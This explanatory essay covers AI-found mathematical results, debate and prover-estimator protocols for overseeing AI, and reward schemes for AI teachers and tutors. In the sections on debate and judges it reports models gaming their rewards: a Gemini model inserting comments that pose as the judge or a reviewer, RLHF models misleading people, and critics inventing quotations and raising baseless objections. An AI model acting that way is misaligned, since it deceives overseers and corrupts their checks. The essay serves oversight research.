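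One result was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about maps made of polynomials. The Jacobian determinant is a quantity calculated from a map's derivatives. If it isn't zero at a point, the map can be reversed near that point. The conjecture held that a polynomial map can be reversed everywhere if its determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. Work with Anthropic's model Claude Fable led to this map in three variables:

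$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but F sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Since three inputs give the same output, nobody can recover the input from the output, and the conjecture is false.

A patient student could verify this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it in Isabelle. Their entry is dated 20 July, the day of the announcement, and verifications in Lean appeared the same day. These checks give little idea of why such a map should exist. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, wrote that the counterexample looks like a "massive miracle". For the determinant to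 be constant, about 1,300 coefficients would normally have to vanish, but each of the map's three components has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

In an explanation published a day after the announcement, Tao builds the map from multiplication. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Most cubics are a product of three different linear factors. Any of the three can serve as the linear polynomial while the other two make up the quadratic, so three different inputs give the same cubic. If the linear and quadratic polynomials have no root in common, a small change can't cause a root of one to be confused with a root of the other, so the multiplication can still be reversed locally.

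The remaining problem is to restrict the inputs to a set that polynomial formulas can turn into ordinary three-dimensional space. There are three essentially different ways to try this with a flat slice of the cubics, and one works. Tao verified by calculation that it works but had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. The explanation as a whole makes most of the counterexample much less mysterious, but it was written after the model found the map and doesn't describe how the model did so.

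A result can be even further from human understanding and still pass a formal check. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a faster method for deciding whether certain logical formulas can be true, and refutes a standard assumption about how hard this is. An internal Claude model found the method, and the result has a formal version in Lean. The website that hosts the paper labels it "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts", so it records understanding separately from verification.

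### Rewriting the 3SUM proof

People explained the AI's result on a problem called 3SUM before a computer certified their paper. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to n², and after decades of work nobody had lowered the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented an algorithm with an exponent of 1.9992 and a similar improvement for finding shortest paths in networks.

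Claude found the central algorithm in a session that produced 16 million tokens without human input, after an Anthropic employee gave it a related task in cryptography. Anthropic shared the algorithm with the two researchers in September. They presented it differently, replaced one of Claude's arguments with results from the literature, and added a version that can answer questions that arrive later. Anthropic had a model check the main results in Lean only after the researchers had finished writing.

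The two researchers were unusually well prepared to explain the proof because they had already tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. An AI proof based on ideas that no expert had considered might take much longer to explain. Separating the solver from the explainer did not reduce Claude's performance, but it meant that skilled people had to work on the explanation.

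Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, published a shorter version nine days later, with the help of many AI agents. The main task is to calculate selected entries of a product of two matrices. In the basic step, each entry is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂, which normally takes two multiplications. Karingula and Lovett set p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂. With any numbers r, s, t₁, t₂ and t₃, they then form two products for each j from 1 to 3:

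$$A_j = (s + p_j)(t_j + q_j), \qquad B_j = (r - p_j)\,t_j$$

Adding these six products and subtracting a seventh gives the entry:

$$p_1q_1 + p_2q_2 = (A_1 + B_1) + (A_2 + B_2) + (A_3 + B_3) - (r + s)(t_1 + t_2 + t_3)$$

A reader can check this by expanding A_j + B_j, which gives (r + s)t_j + sq_j + p_jq_j. When these are summed over the three values of j, the (r + s)t_j terms cancel against the seventh product, the sq_j terms add up to zero, and the p_jq_j terms give the required entry.

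Used for a single entry, the identity takes seven multiplications instead of two. But it holds for any values of r, s and t, and the proof uses values that let k different entries share each of the first six products. The seventh is calculated separately for each entry, so the average is 1 + 6/k multiplications per entry, or about 1.07 when k = 81. The full algorithm applies this step repeatedly and calculates only the values needed for the selected entries.

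The simpler proof gives a weaker result. Karingula and Lovett show that the exponent for 3SUM is below 2, but they don't try to make it as small as possible. Their proof would fail Kim and Lee's test for a faithful translation, because the final answer has changed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams made a similar but smaller concession, concentrating on a simpler presentation although they knew how to improve their exponents slightly. In both cases, readers can still learn the method from the shorter proof and take the better exponent from the longer one.

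## Arguing to win before a judge

In a prover-verifier game, a model has to convince a weaker model that its solution is right. Debate adds an opponent that can reply. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two copies of a model argue before a human judge and that the winner be rewarded. The reward depends only on the judge's vote, so this is a performance objective, but Irving and colleagues expected it to produce arguments that the judge could follow and check.

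Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. If Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali, the judge may prefer Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice can reply that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob can reply that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They follow one line of argument until they reach a point that the judge can decide, rather than listing everything relevant to the choice. After training, a user can ask the model for its answer without holding a debate.

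The case for debate has four premises:

1. If an answer or a supporting statement is wrong, a strong opponent can find the flaw.
2. The opponent can narrow the disagreement to a point that the judge is able to decide.
3. A debater who lies usually loses to one who exposes the lie.
4. Training brings both debaters close to their best possible play.

If all four are true, a model wins most often by giving right answers and supporting them with true statements that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

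Counting primes shows how the narrowing works. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice says there are 26, with 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. Bob knows that only 10 are above 50 and challenges that half, so Alice has to split it again. After about seven splits, Alice is claiming that a single number, such as 57, is prime, and the judge finds that it is 3 times 19. The judge has done a few additions and checked one number. For a range of a million numbers, about 20 splits would be enough.

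Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing time could settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems, by hearing a debate in which both sides play perfectly. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only questions whose answers come with a proof that is quick to check. The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power.

In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. With randomly chosen pixels, it named 59.4 per cent of the digits correctly. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 74.4 per cent of the time. This rose to 88.9 per cent when the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, but then the judge was choosing between two digits instead of ten. The debaters also couldn't lie about the pixels themselves,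 whereas in a debate using words they could lie about almost anything.

Irving and colleagues considered whether training for debate would make a model weaker. Arguing well may take capacity that a model could otherwise use to find answers, but looking for counterarguments may be a good way to find them.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Bob wins the argument about primes because he can tell which half of Alice's count is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case, taken from earlier work by Barnes, in which he can't. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the claim is false, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. Alice divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges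 and says of each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these ten statements is false but can only guess which.

In an obfuscated argument, the judge can understand every statement but can't check the argument, and the opponent can't help the judge do so. Such arguments also came up in Barnes's experiments without anyone planning them.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates that an honest side can win with a practical amount of computing, even against an opponent with far more. The drawback is that the debaters have to write out a complete argument that people could judge, rather than going straight to the disputed point. Prover-estimator debate keeps the narrowing but changes Bob's task:

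1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits the supporting argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true.
3. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

Alice earns more the further off Bob's probability is, but only if she correctly says whether it is too high or too low. In the example, Bob can give each of the ten statements a probability of 0.9. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she will probably pick a true one, where Bob is off by only 0.1. If Alice hides the flaw among ten smaller claims in the next round, that error shrinks to about 0.01. Bob now only needs to be suspicious to the right degree and no longer has to find the flaw.

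Bob could also defeat a good argument by casting slight doubt on many of its parts. The theorem therefore requires the argument to be stable. Suppose each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, no matter how the errors are correlated. If two thirds of studies support a drug, the majority changes only if at least a quarter of the supporting studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. A proof with 1,000 essential steps has a ρ of 1,000.

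A correct argument loses if it has no stable form, so the protocol rejects some right answers to avoid accepting wrong ones. The guaranteed reward for honesty can also be tiny. With a ρ of 4 and three levels of splitting, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of 1/256 on a scale from −1 to 1. In real training, random variation might hide such a small advantage. The paper's July 2026 version corrects an earlier preprint, whose definition of stability made the main theorem wrong.

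Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model to play prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou argue that the small scale isn't the only reason, and that training may fail to find strategies that are best in theory. Their experiment is too limited to establish this, because they updated the prover at most 20 times and trained the estimator to match a stronger model's verdicts, whereas in the theory the estimator is rewarded for keeping the prover's winnings low.

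### Persuasive debaters and more accurate judges

Many of the early experiments gave debaters information that the judge lacked. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a typical set-up in which debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge can't see the story, but the system certifies the debaters' quotations from it. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human approval, where nobody argues against the model.

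In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models made weaker judges more accurate. Choosing the most persuasive of several possible arguments made the judges more accurate still. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained the debaters to win and found that this also improved judges' accuracy. But another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, found that debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no private information.

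These debaters were weak by the standards of 2026. Certified quotations also made their arguments unusually easy to settle, because a debater with the right answer could often quote a passage that proved it. Debates about policy or research plans may have no comparable evidence.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, compared rewards for persuasion and for truth in otherwise identical debates. They left the language model unchanged and evolved the strategies it was instructed to argue with. They started with 35 strategies in seven families, such as appeals to reason, authority or emotion. In each of 20 generations, they replaced the weaker half of almost every family with variations on the stronger half. In the persuasion version, a strategy rose in the rankings by winning, whether or not its answer was right. In the truth version,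 two strategies worked as a team and rose when the judge chose the right answer.

Reedi and colleagues found that strategies selected for persuasion were at least as accurate on new questions as those selected for truth. They emphasise that the gap between accuracy on familiar and new questions was also up to 13.94 per cent smaller for the persuasion strategies, but if accuracy on new questions is the same, a smaller gap only means lower accuracy on familiar ones. The more useful result is that rewarding persuasion worked about as well as rewarding truth, without anyone telling the system which answers were right.

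In one run, strategies with higher win ratings also led to more accurate judges, with a correlation of 0.89. The strategies included a family that the researchers deliberately kept bad, which makes a high correlation easier to get. In another run, appeals to reason led for much of it, but deceptive strategies overtook them in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy in debates between two copies of the same strategy, so a deceptive argument always met an equally skilled opponent.

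### Persuasion without an opponent

Developers often train language models on human approval, by asking people to rate answers and making highly rated answers more likely. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed that this can encourage answers that are convincing but factually wrong. The incentive is easy to write down. Let p be the share of problems that a model solves, let a_c be the probability that the judge accepts a correct solution, and let a_w be the probability that the judge accepts a wrong one. The model's average reward is

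$$a_w + p\,(a_c - a_w)$$

Suppose the model solves 70 per cent of the problems, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of correct solutions and 30 per cent of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.72. Solving another five problems in every hundred would raise it to 0.75. Getting the judge to accept 40 per cent of the wrong solutions would raise it by the same amount, and may be much easier to learn.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed this with a language model as the judge. They trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics and rewarded it when a weaker, unchanging Gemini model accepted its answers. They used an answer key only to measure accuracy. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell. The model began inserting comments into its solutions that appeared to come from the judge or a reviewer. By the time training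 was 30 per cent complete, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Requiring the model to write short numbered steps, so that the judge could check them one at a time, didn't protect the judge. Accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell faster than without this requirement. The team suspects that the format used up capacity the model needed for the mathematics.

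### Training with a critic

In the debate version, Alice writes the solution and Bob criticises it in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Alice and Bob are the same model with different instructions. The judge reads both texts and votes eight times. If six votes go to Alice, Alice earns 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The table gives the highest accuracy that each kind of training reached on new problems.

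| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45 per cent of the accuracy lost by using a judge in place of the answer key, a gain of two percentage points. This gain is small and comes from four runs with a critic and three without. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak later in training with the critic but dropped without it. On tasks that have no answer key, developers would not know when to stop training because they can't see when accuracy has peaked. Debate needed more training steps to reach its peak, partly because only half of the training examples improved Alice's solutions.

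Bob's critiques were less impressive. In most runs, Bob had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for defeating Alice overrode them. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did later. Some critiques pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, while others quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether its numbers were real or complex. With no word limit, Bob wrote at length and won almost every debate, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post about the work that accuracy collapsed.

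The team also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to under 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply brought accuracy almost back to the level of the ordinary debate, although Alice also learned to use capital letters and accuse Bob.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney, whose job is to argue as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They don't regard a dishonest Bob as a failure in itself. After training, a developer keeps only Alice's first response. This is a reasonable way to improve Alice's answers, but Bob's text is there to train Alice, so no one should trust it as an explanation.

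Wells and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme version of the same pattern. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells's team trained a Qwen model to debate mathematics problems before a weaker judge. The model's solutions became more accurate, but its critic learned to exploit the judge with baseless objections. The model could already solve most of the problems, which were easier than those in the Gemini experiment, so the team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens.

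Accuracy can rise even while the critic is fooling the judge because of how the reward is calculated. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 80 per cent of correct solutions and 95 per cent of wrong ones. Most verdicts on correct solutions are then mistaken, but a correct solution still earns an average reward of 0.20 and a wrong one only 0.05, so training continues to favour correct solutions. Training stops favouring them when the critic is equally successful against correct and wrong solutions, which may be what happened when Bob had no word limit.

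Neither result is more than slight evidence of how well Alice explains. Alice was instructed to give reasoning that a less capable judge could follow, but the judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right, so a solution with faulty reasoning could win. Late in training, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues didn't ask people to check the solutions, so the accuracy figures can't be compared with a human measure of how easy the solutions were to check.

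### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people in five versions of an experiment. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. In the basic version, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements, in three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers had not trained the models to win debates.

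People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, a statistically significant improvement. After consultancy, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which could easily be chance. The debate group started below the 50 per cent that guessing would give, so some of its improvement may just be a return towards the average. A significant change in only one group also doesn't prove that debate works better than consultancy.

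Combining several people's votes after they had read the debate raised accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent with ordinary voting, and from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when votes were weighted by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not measurably improve accuracy further.

Language models judged the same kind of debate with mixed results:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
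|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Most of the models already knew the answers, so they had less to gain than people did. To make the starting points more similar, the researchers also instructed models to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. Prior knowledge therefore can't explain all of the differences between models.

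### When explaining is the best way to win

Debate rewards a good explanation only if explaining is the most reliable way to win, which depends heavily on the opponent. Without a critic, the Gemini model did better by impersonating the judge than by improving its mathematics. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, critics that didn't learn during training gave no better results than having no critic. Even a critic that learns is of little use against an obfuscated argument, because it can't show the judge where the flaw is.

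The judge has to be able to recognise a decisive point. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate worked better than consultancy in code, logic and mathematics when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Carro and colleagues report that the same team found debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate therefore seems to need a judge that can follow the argument without already knowing its conclusion.

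It also matters whether honesty gives a debater an advantage. In an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro and colleagues had four models debate 145 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas. The models won more often when they defended the position they had favoured beforehand. This fits the claim that lying is harder, although the judge was also a language model and may have shared their opinions. But when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those that went against the writer's view more highly, especially for clarity and relevance. A judge who voted for the clearer argument would therefore have tended to favour debaters arguing against their own views.

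Even a capable critic may struggle to explain an error to the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested this by basing Bob's reward on the answer key instead. Bob learned to say fairly accurately whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly in a second version that required convincing the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too resistant to changing its verdict. In an ordinary debate, Bob can avoid this difficulty by exploiting one of the judge's blind spots, which earns the same reward as explaining a real mistake.

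## Rewarding a teacher for its student's results

In a debate, the reward comes from a judge's vote, and a debater can win that vote without helping the judge understand anything. A developer can instead reward a teacher for how well a student does on a problem after receiving the teacher's explanation. This comes close to rewarding explanations for being instructive, though how close depends largely on what the developer counts as doing well and on whether the student is a person.

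### Scoring an explanation by the student's predictions

Developers often train a small language model on the reasoning of a large one that learned to reason from rewards for correct answers. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, argue that such rewards develop the wrong skill for teaching. A schoolteacher can look up the answer, and the hard part is explaining how to reach it in steps the class can follow. The researchers, at the Japanese company Sakana AI, trained a teacher model that receives both the question and the solution and writes only the explanation connecting them.

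The teacher and the student that helps to score it are both Qwen models with seven billion parameters. Scoring an explanation takes three steps:

1. The teacher reads the question and the solution, then writes an explanation.
2. The student reads the question and the explanation, and a program records the probability that the student gives to each token of the solution.
3. The program also compares the teacher's and the student's predictions for each token of the explanation. Here the student has the question and the explanation so far, but not the solution.

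Let p_k be the student's probability for token k of the solution, and let D_j measure how far the two models disagree about token j of the explanation. The reward is

$$r = \left[\operatorname{avg}_k \log p_k + \alpha \min_k \log p_k\right] - \lambda \left[\operatorname{avg}_j D_j + \alpha \max_j D_j\right]$$

The first bracket is high when the explanation leads the student to expect the right solution. The second is high when the explanation contains steps that the student would find implausible. Cetin and colleagues set λ to 3 and α to 0.01. The disagreement D_j is a Kullback–Leibler divergence,

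$$D_j = \sum_w T_j(w) \log \frac{T_j(w)}{S_j(w)}$$

where T_j(w) and S_j(w) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to w as the next token.

Suppose the problem is to find the positive number x with x² + x = 20. A teacher that has been given the answer might begin "x is 4" with probability 0.9, while the student would do so with probability 0.01. If only one other opening were possible, D would be about 3.8. If the teacher instead began by moving the 20 to the left-hand side with probability 0.9, and the student would do that with probability 0.6, D would be about 0.2.

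If the reward consisted only of the first bracket, the teacher could earn a high reward by repeating the solution. Language models tend to repeat text they have just read, so the student would predict the solution almost perfectly without learning how to reach it. This happened when Cetin and colleagues set λ to zero. For a problem about how many sheets of paper it takes to print N pages double-sided, the teacher's "explanation" was a copy of the finished solution. Students trained on such texts averaged 34.1 per cent on three tests, compared with 39.2 per cent before training and 49.5 per cent with the full reward.

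The minimum and maximum stop the teacher from improving the averages by hiding a difficult step among many easy ones. Without the minimum and maximum, the teacher padded its explanations with repetition, and the students' average fell to 47.4 per cent.

### Better training data from a smaller teacher

Cetin and colleagues then had the teacher explain about 17,000 mathematics and coding problems, and trained new students on the explanations. They compared these students with others trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about the same problems. Another team had tidied up that reasoning with a second language model. R1 has almost 100 times as many parameters as the teacher.

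| Student | Training text | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | Graduate-level science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | None | 10.0% | 74.2% | 33.3% | 39.2% |
| 7 billion | R1's reasoning | 20.0% | 82.0% | 37.8% | 46.6% |
| 7 billion | Small teacher's explanations | 23.3% | 82.8% | 42.4% | 49.5% |
| 32 billion | None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% | 53.2% |
| 32 billion | R1's reasoning | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% | 71.5% |
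| 32 billion | Small teacher's explanations | 66.7% | 93.4% | 59.6% | 73.2% |

The differences are smaller than they look. AIME has only 30 problems a year and each student answered each problem once, so the small teacher's advantage there is a single problem for both sizes of student. That problem accounts for nearly two thirds of the difference between the 32-billion-parameter students' averages. When the students trained on only 1,000 problems, the small teacher's advantage in averages was larger, at 47.4 against 42.4 per cent for the smaller student and 71.4 against 65.6 for the larger. On a separate coding test, the smaller student did slightly worse with the small teacher's explanations than with R1's reasoning.

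Even a tie with R1 would be remarkable, because the teacher started from a model that solves a tenth of the AIME problems, and its explanations helped a larger model solve two thirds of them. A model can evidently explain solutions that it would rarely find itself. But R1 was never rewarded for teaching, so the comparison doesn't show that strong solvers make poor teachers. R1 might do even better if it were given the solutions and trained with the same reward. Cetin and colleagues didn't report whether learning to teach changed their model's ability to solve problems.

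The small teacher also had help from R1, since it first trained briefly on examples of R1's reasoning. Before reinforcement learning began, the team had it write 16 explanations for each problem and ranked them with the reward formula. The top-ranked explanations already gave students about 90 per cent of the improvement that R1's own texts did.

All of these students are language models. Training adjusts their parameters to make the teacher's text more likely, which is not how people learn. The teacher's explanations were on average 39 per cent longer than R1's reasoning, which the readers recruited by Bhambri and colleagues had already found tiring. They also contain phrases such as "let me check another example", as if the teacher were still looking for the answer, which it had from the start. The explanations help train certain Qwen models, but nobody has tested whether they help people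 learn.

### Teachers that work with what the student has

A tutor usually has to start from a pupil's half-finished and possibly mistaken attempt. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, trained a teacher model to do this. They collected unfinished solutions from a 1.7-billion-parameter student model and had a 4-billion-parameter teacher continue them without changing what the student had written. They rewarded the teacher if it reached the right final answer. For comparison, they trained another copy of the teacher to solve problems from the beginning, with the same reward.

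Each teacher then trained a student by scoring every token of the student's solutions. This training raised the probability of tokens to which the teacher assigned a higher probability than the student did. In a second version, the teacher also wrote short stretches of the solutions in the student's place. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics tests.

| Teacher | Teacher alone | Teacher continuing student's work | Student trained by scoring | Student trained by scoring and takeovers |
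|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8% | 53.7% | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Trained on whole problems | 61.6% | 54.2% | 39.4% | 45.4% |
| Trained on student's attempts | 60.2% | 56.7% | 41.3% | 47.7% |

Ordinary training made the teacher 3.8 points better at solving problems, and its student gained almost nothing. Training on the student's attempts left the teacher 1.4 points behind the ordinarily trained one at solving, but its student scored about two points higher. This measures the trade-off between solving and teaching fairly directly. Both skills still improved over the original teacher's, so the trade-off is about how to use a limited amount of training. Although the reward measured only performance, changing where the teacher started was enough to make it a better teacher.

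In *WST* (Ge, Li and Huang, 2025), the teacher is weaker than the student. A model with 1.5 billion parameters writes instructions for a mathematics model with seven billion, and earns

$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k - b$$

where g_k is the student's score on attempt k with the instructions and b is its average score without them. Useless instructions earn about zero and misleading ones lose points. After this training, the small teacher's instructions improved the student's results in most of the tests. Instructions from GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, made results slightly worse on grade-school mathematics. Ge and colleagues report a gain of 98 per cent on harder mathematics, but it is a relative gain, so its size in problems solved depends on how low the student started.

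The student's parameters never change in this experiment, and the instructions are about the problem it is working on. The instructions may help with that problem without making the student better at the next one, like the chess advice that stayed on the screen in the trial by Cui and colleagues.

### Whether good solvers make poor tutors

When tutoring people, a model also often has to hold back an answer it knows. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can do this by giving each one a conversation in which a pupil had made a mistake and having it write the tutor's next reply. A small scoring model, trained to rate questions and hints above finished answers, then compared the reply with one from a human teacher. The scoring model could tell an expert teacher's reply from a novice's 84 per cent of the time.

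| Model | Problems solved | Replies preferred to a human teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | 88% | 6% |
| SocraticLM, the same model after training as a tutor | 73% | 39% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 60% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 91% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro, Google's tutoring model | 94% | 64% |

Macina and colleagues conclude that solving and teaching appear to trade off. The first two rows of the table support this, but the rest don't. The two Llama models are 31 points apart at solving but about equal at tutoring, and LearnLM is the best solver and ties for the best tutor. Some of the weakness at tutoring may also come from the models' default behaviour rather than a lack of skill. When the instructions described how a good tutor behaves, GPT-4o's score rose from 50 to 82 per cent without further training. *From Solver to Tutor*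 (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a later benchmark on which leading models also struggled to apply teaching principles, despite doing well on problems with checkable answers. Training on tutoring conversations improved their scores substantially.

SocraticLM's 15-point loss is uncertain too. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two models on the same collection of problems, with four worked examples in the instructions, and found a loss of only 4.9 points.

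Their main experiment trained a tutor by reinforcement learning. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters tutored a simulated student, played by a Llama model, and earned

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{ped}} - 1)$$

Here r_sol is the share of the student's post-conversation attempts that were correct. The other term, r_ped, is 1 if language models acting as judges found the conversation helpful and free of leaked answers, and 0 otherwise. A rejected conversation lowers the tutor's reward by λ.

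| λ | Rise in student's solve rate (points) | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With λ at zero, the tutor gave away the answer, as Sakana's teacher had done without the second term in its reward. A modest penalty removed most of the leaks but lowered the student's solve rate by about five points. The tutor with λ at 1.0 did worse on both measures than the one at 1.25 and so lies below the frontier, probably in part because of chance differences between training runs.

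In a variant of this training, the tutor's own problem-solving accuracy fell only slightly, from 86.8 to 86.1 per cent on grade-school problems and from 75.4 to 73.6 on harder ones. Fine-tuning the same model on examples of good tutoring lowered the two figures to 79.5 and 66.0. The effect on problem-solving may therefore depend more on how developers teach a model to tutor than on whether they do. But on the problem-solving part of *MathTutorBench*, tutors trained by reinforcement learning had larger drops, from 87 per cent to 79 with λ at 0.75 and to 83 with λ at 1.25.

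These scores don't measure how much a person would learn. The simulated student attempts the same problem again with the conversation still available, so it can copy a leaked answer and count as a success. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a proper measure would be a delayed test on new problems.

### What people could do without the tutor

Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a mathematics tutor for high-school students in a 2025 trial. Students with a relatively unrestricted version of it did better during practice, but on a later exam without help they did worse than students who had never had AI. A version instructed to give hints rather than answers largely removed the harm, according to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026). This doesn't mean the hints produced a gain, according to *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business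 Education* (2026). Better scores during practice with a tutor are therefore weak evidence of learning.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google and the mathematics platform Eedi with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. A pupil who got a question wrong received a prepared hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM. The pupil then retried the question and later moved on to a new topic.

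| Help | Same question, second attempt | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Human tutoring was 26 points better than a hint on the repeated question but less than five points better on the next topic, so most of the immediate advantage evidently came from help with that one question. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next topic is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.4 to 12.4. LearnLM's result also comes from a model and a person working together, because human tutors checked every message it drafted and changed about a quarter of them, most often because it kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience.

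The largest of these trials, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), compared unsupervised AI tutors. It tested 2,383 people on questions like those in the GRE, an American exam for graduate school admission. Participants took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test without help. After adjustment for starting scores, AI tutoring raised results by 6.2 percentage points more than the videos did, or between one and two extra correct answers out of 27. Human tutoring raised them by 7.0 points more than the videos did. AI and human tutoring were statistically equivalent overall and in mathematics, but the trial couldn't establish equivalence for the verbal questions.

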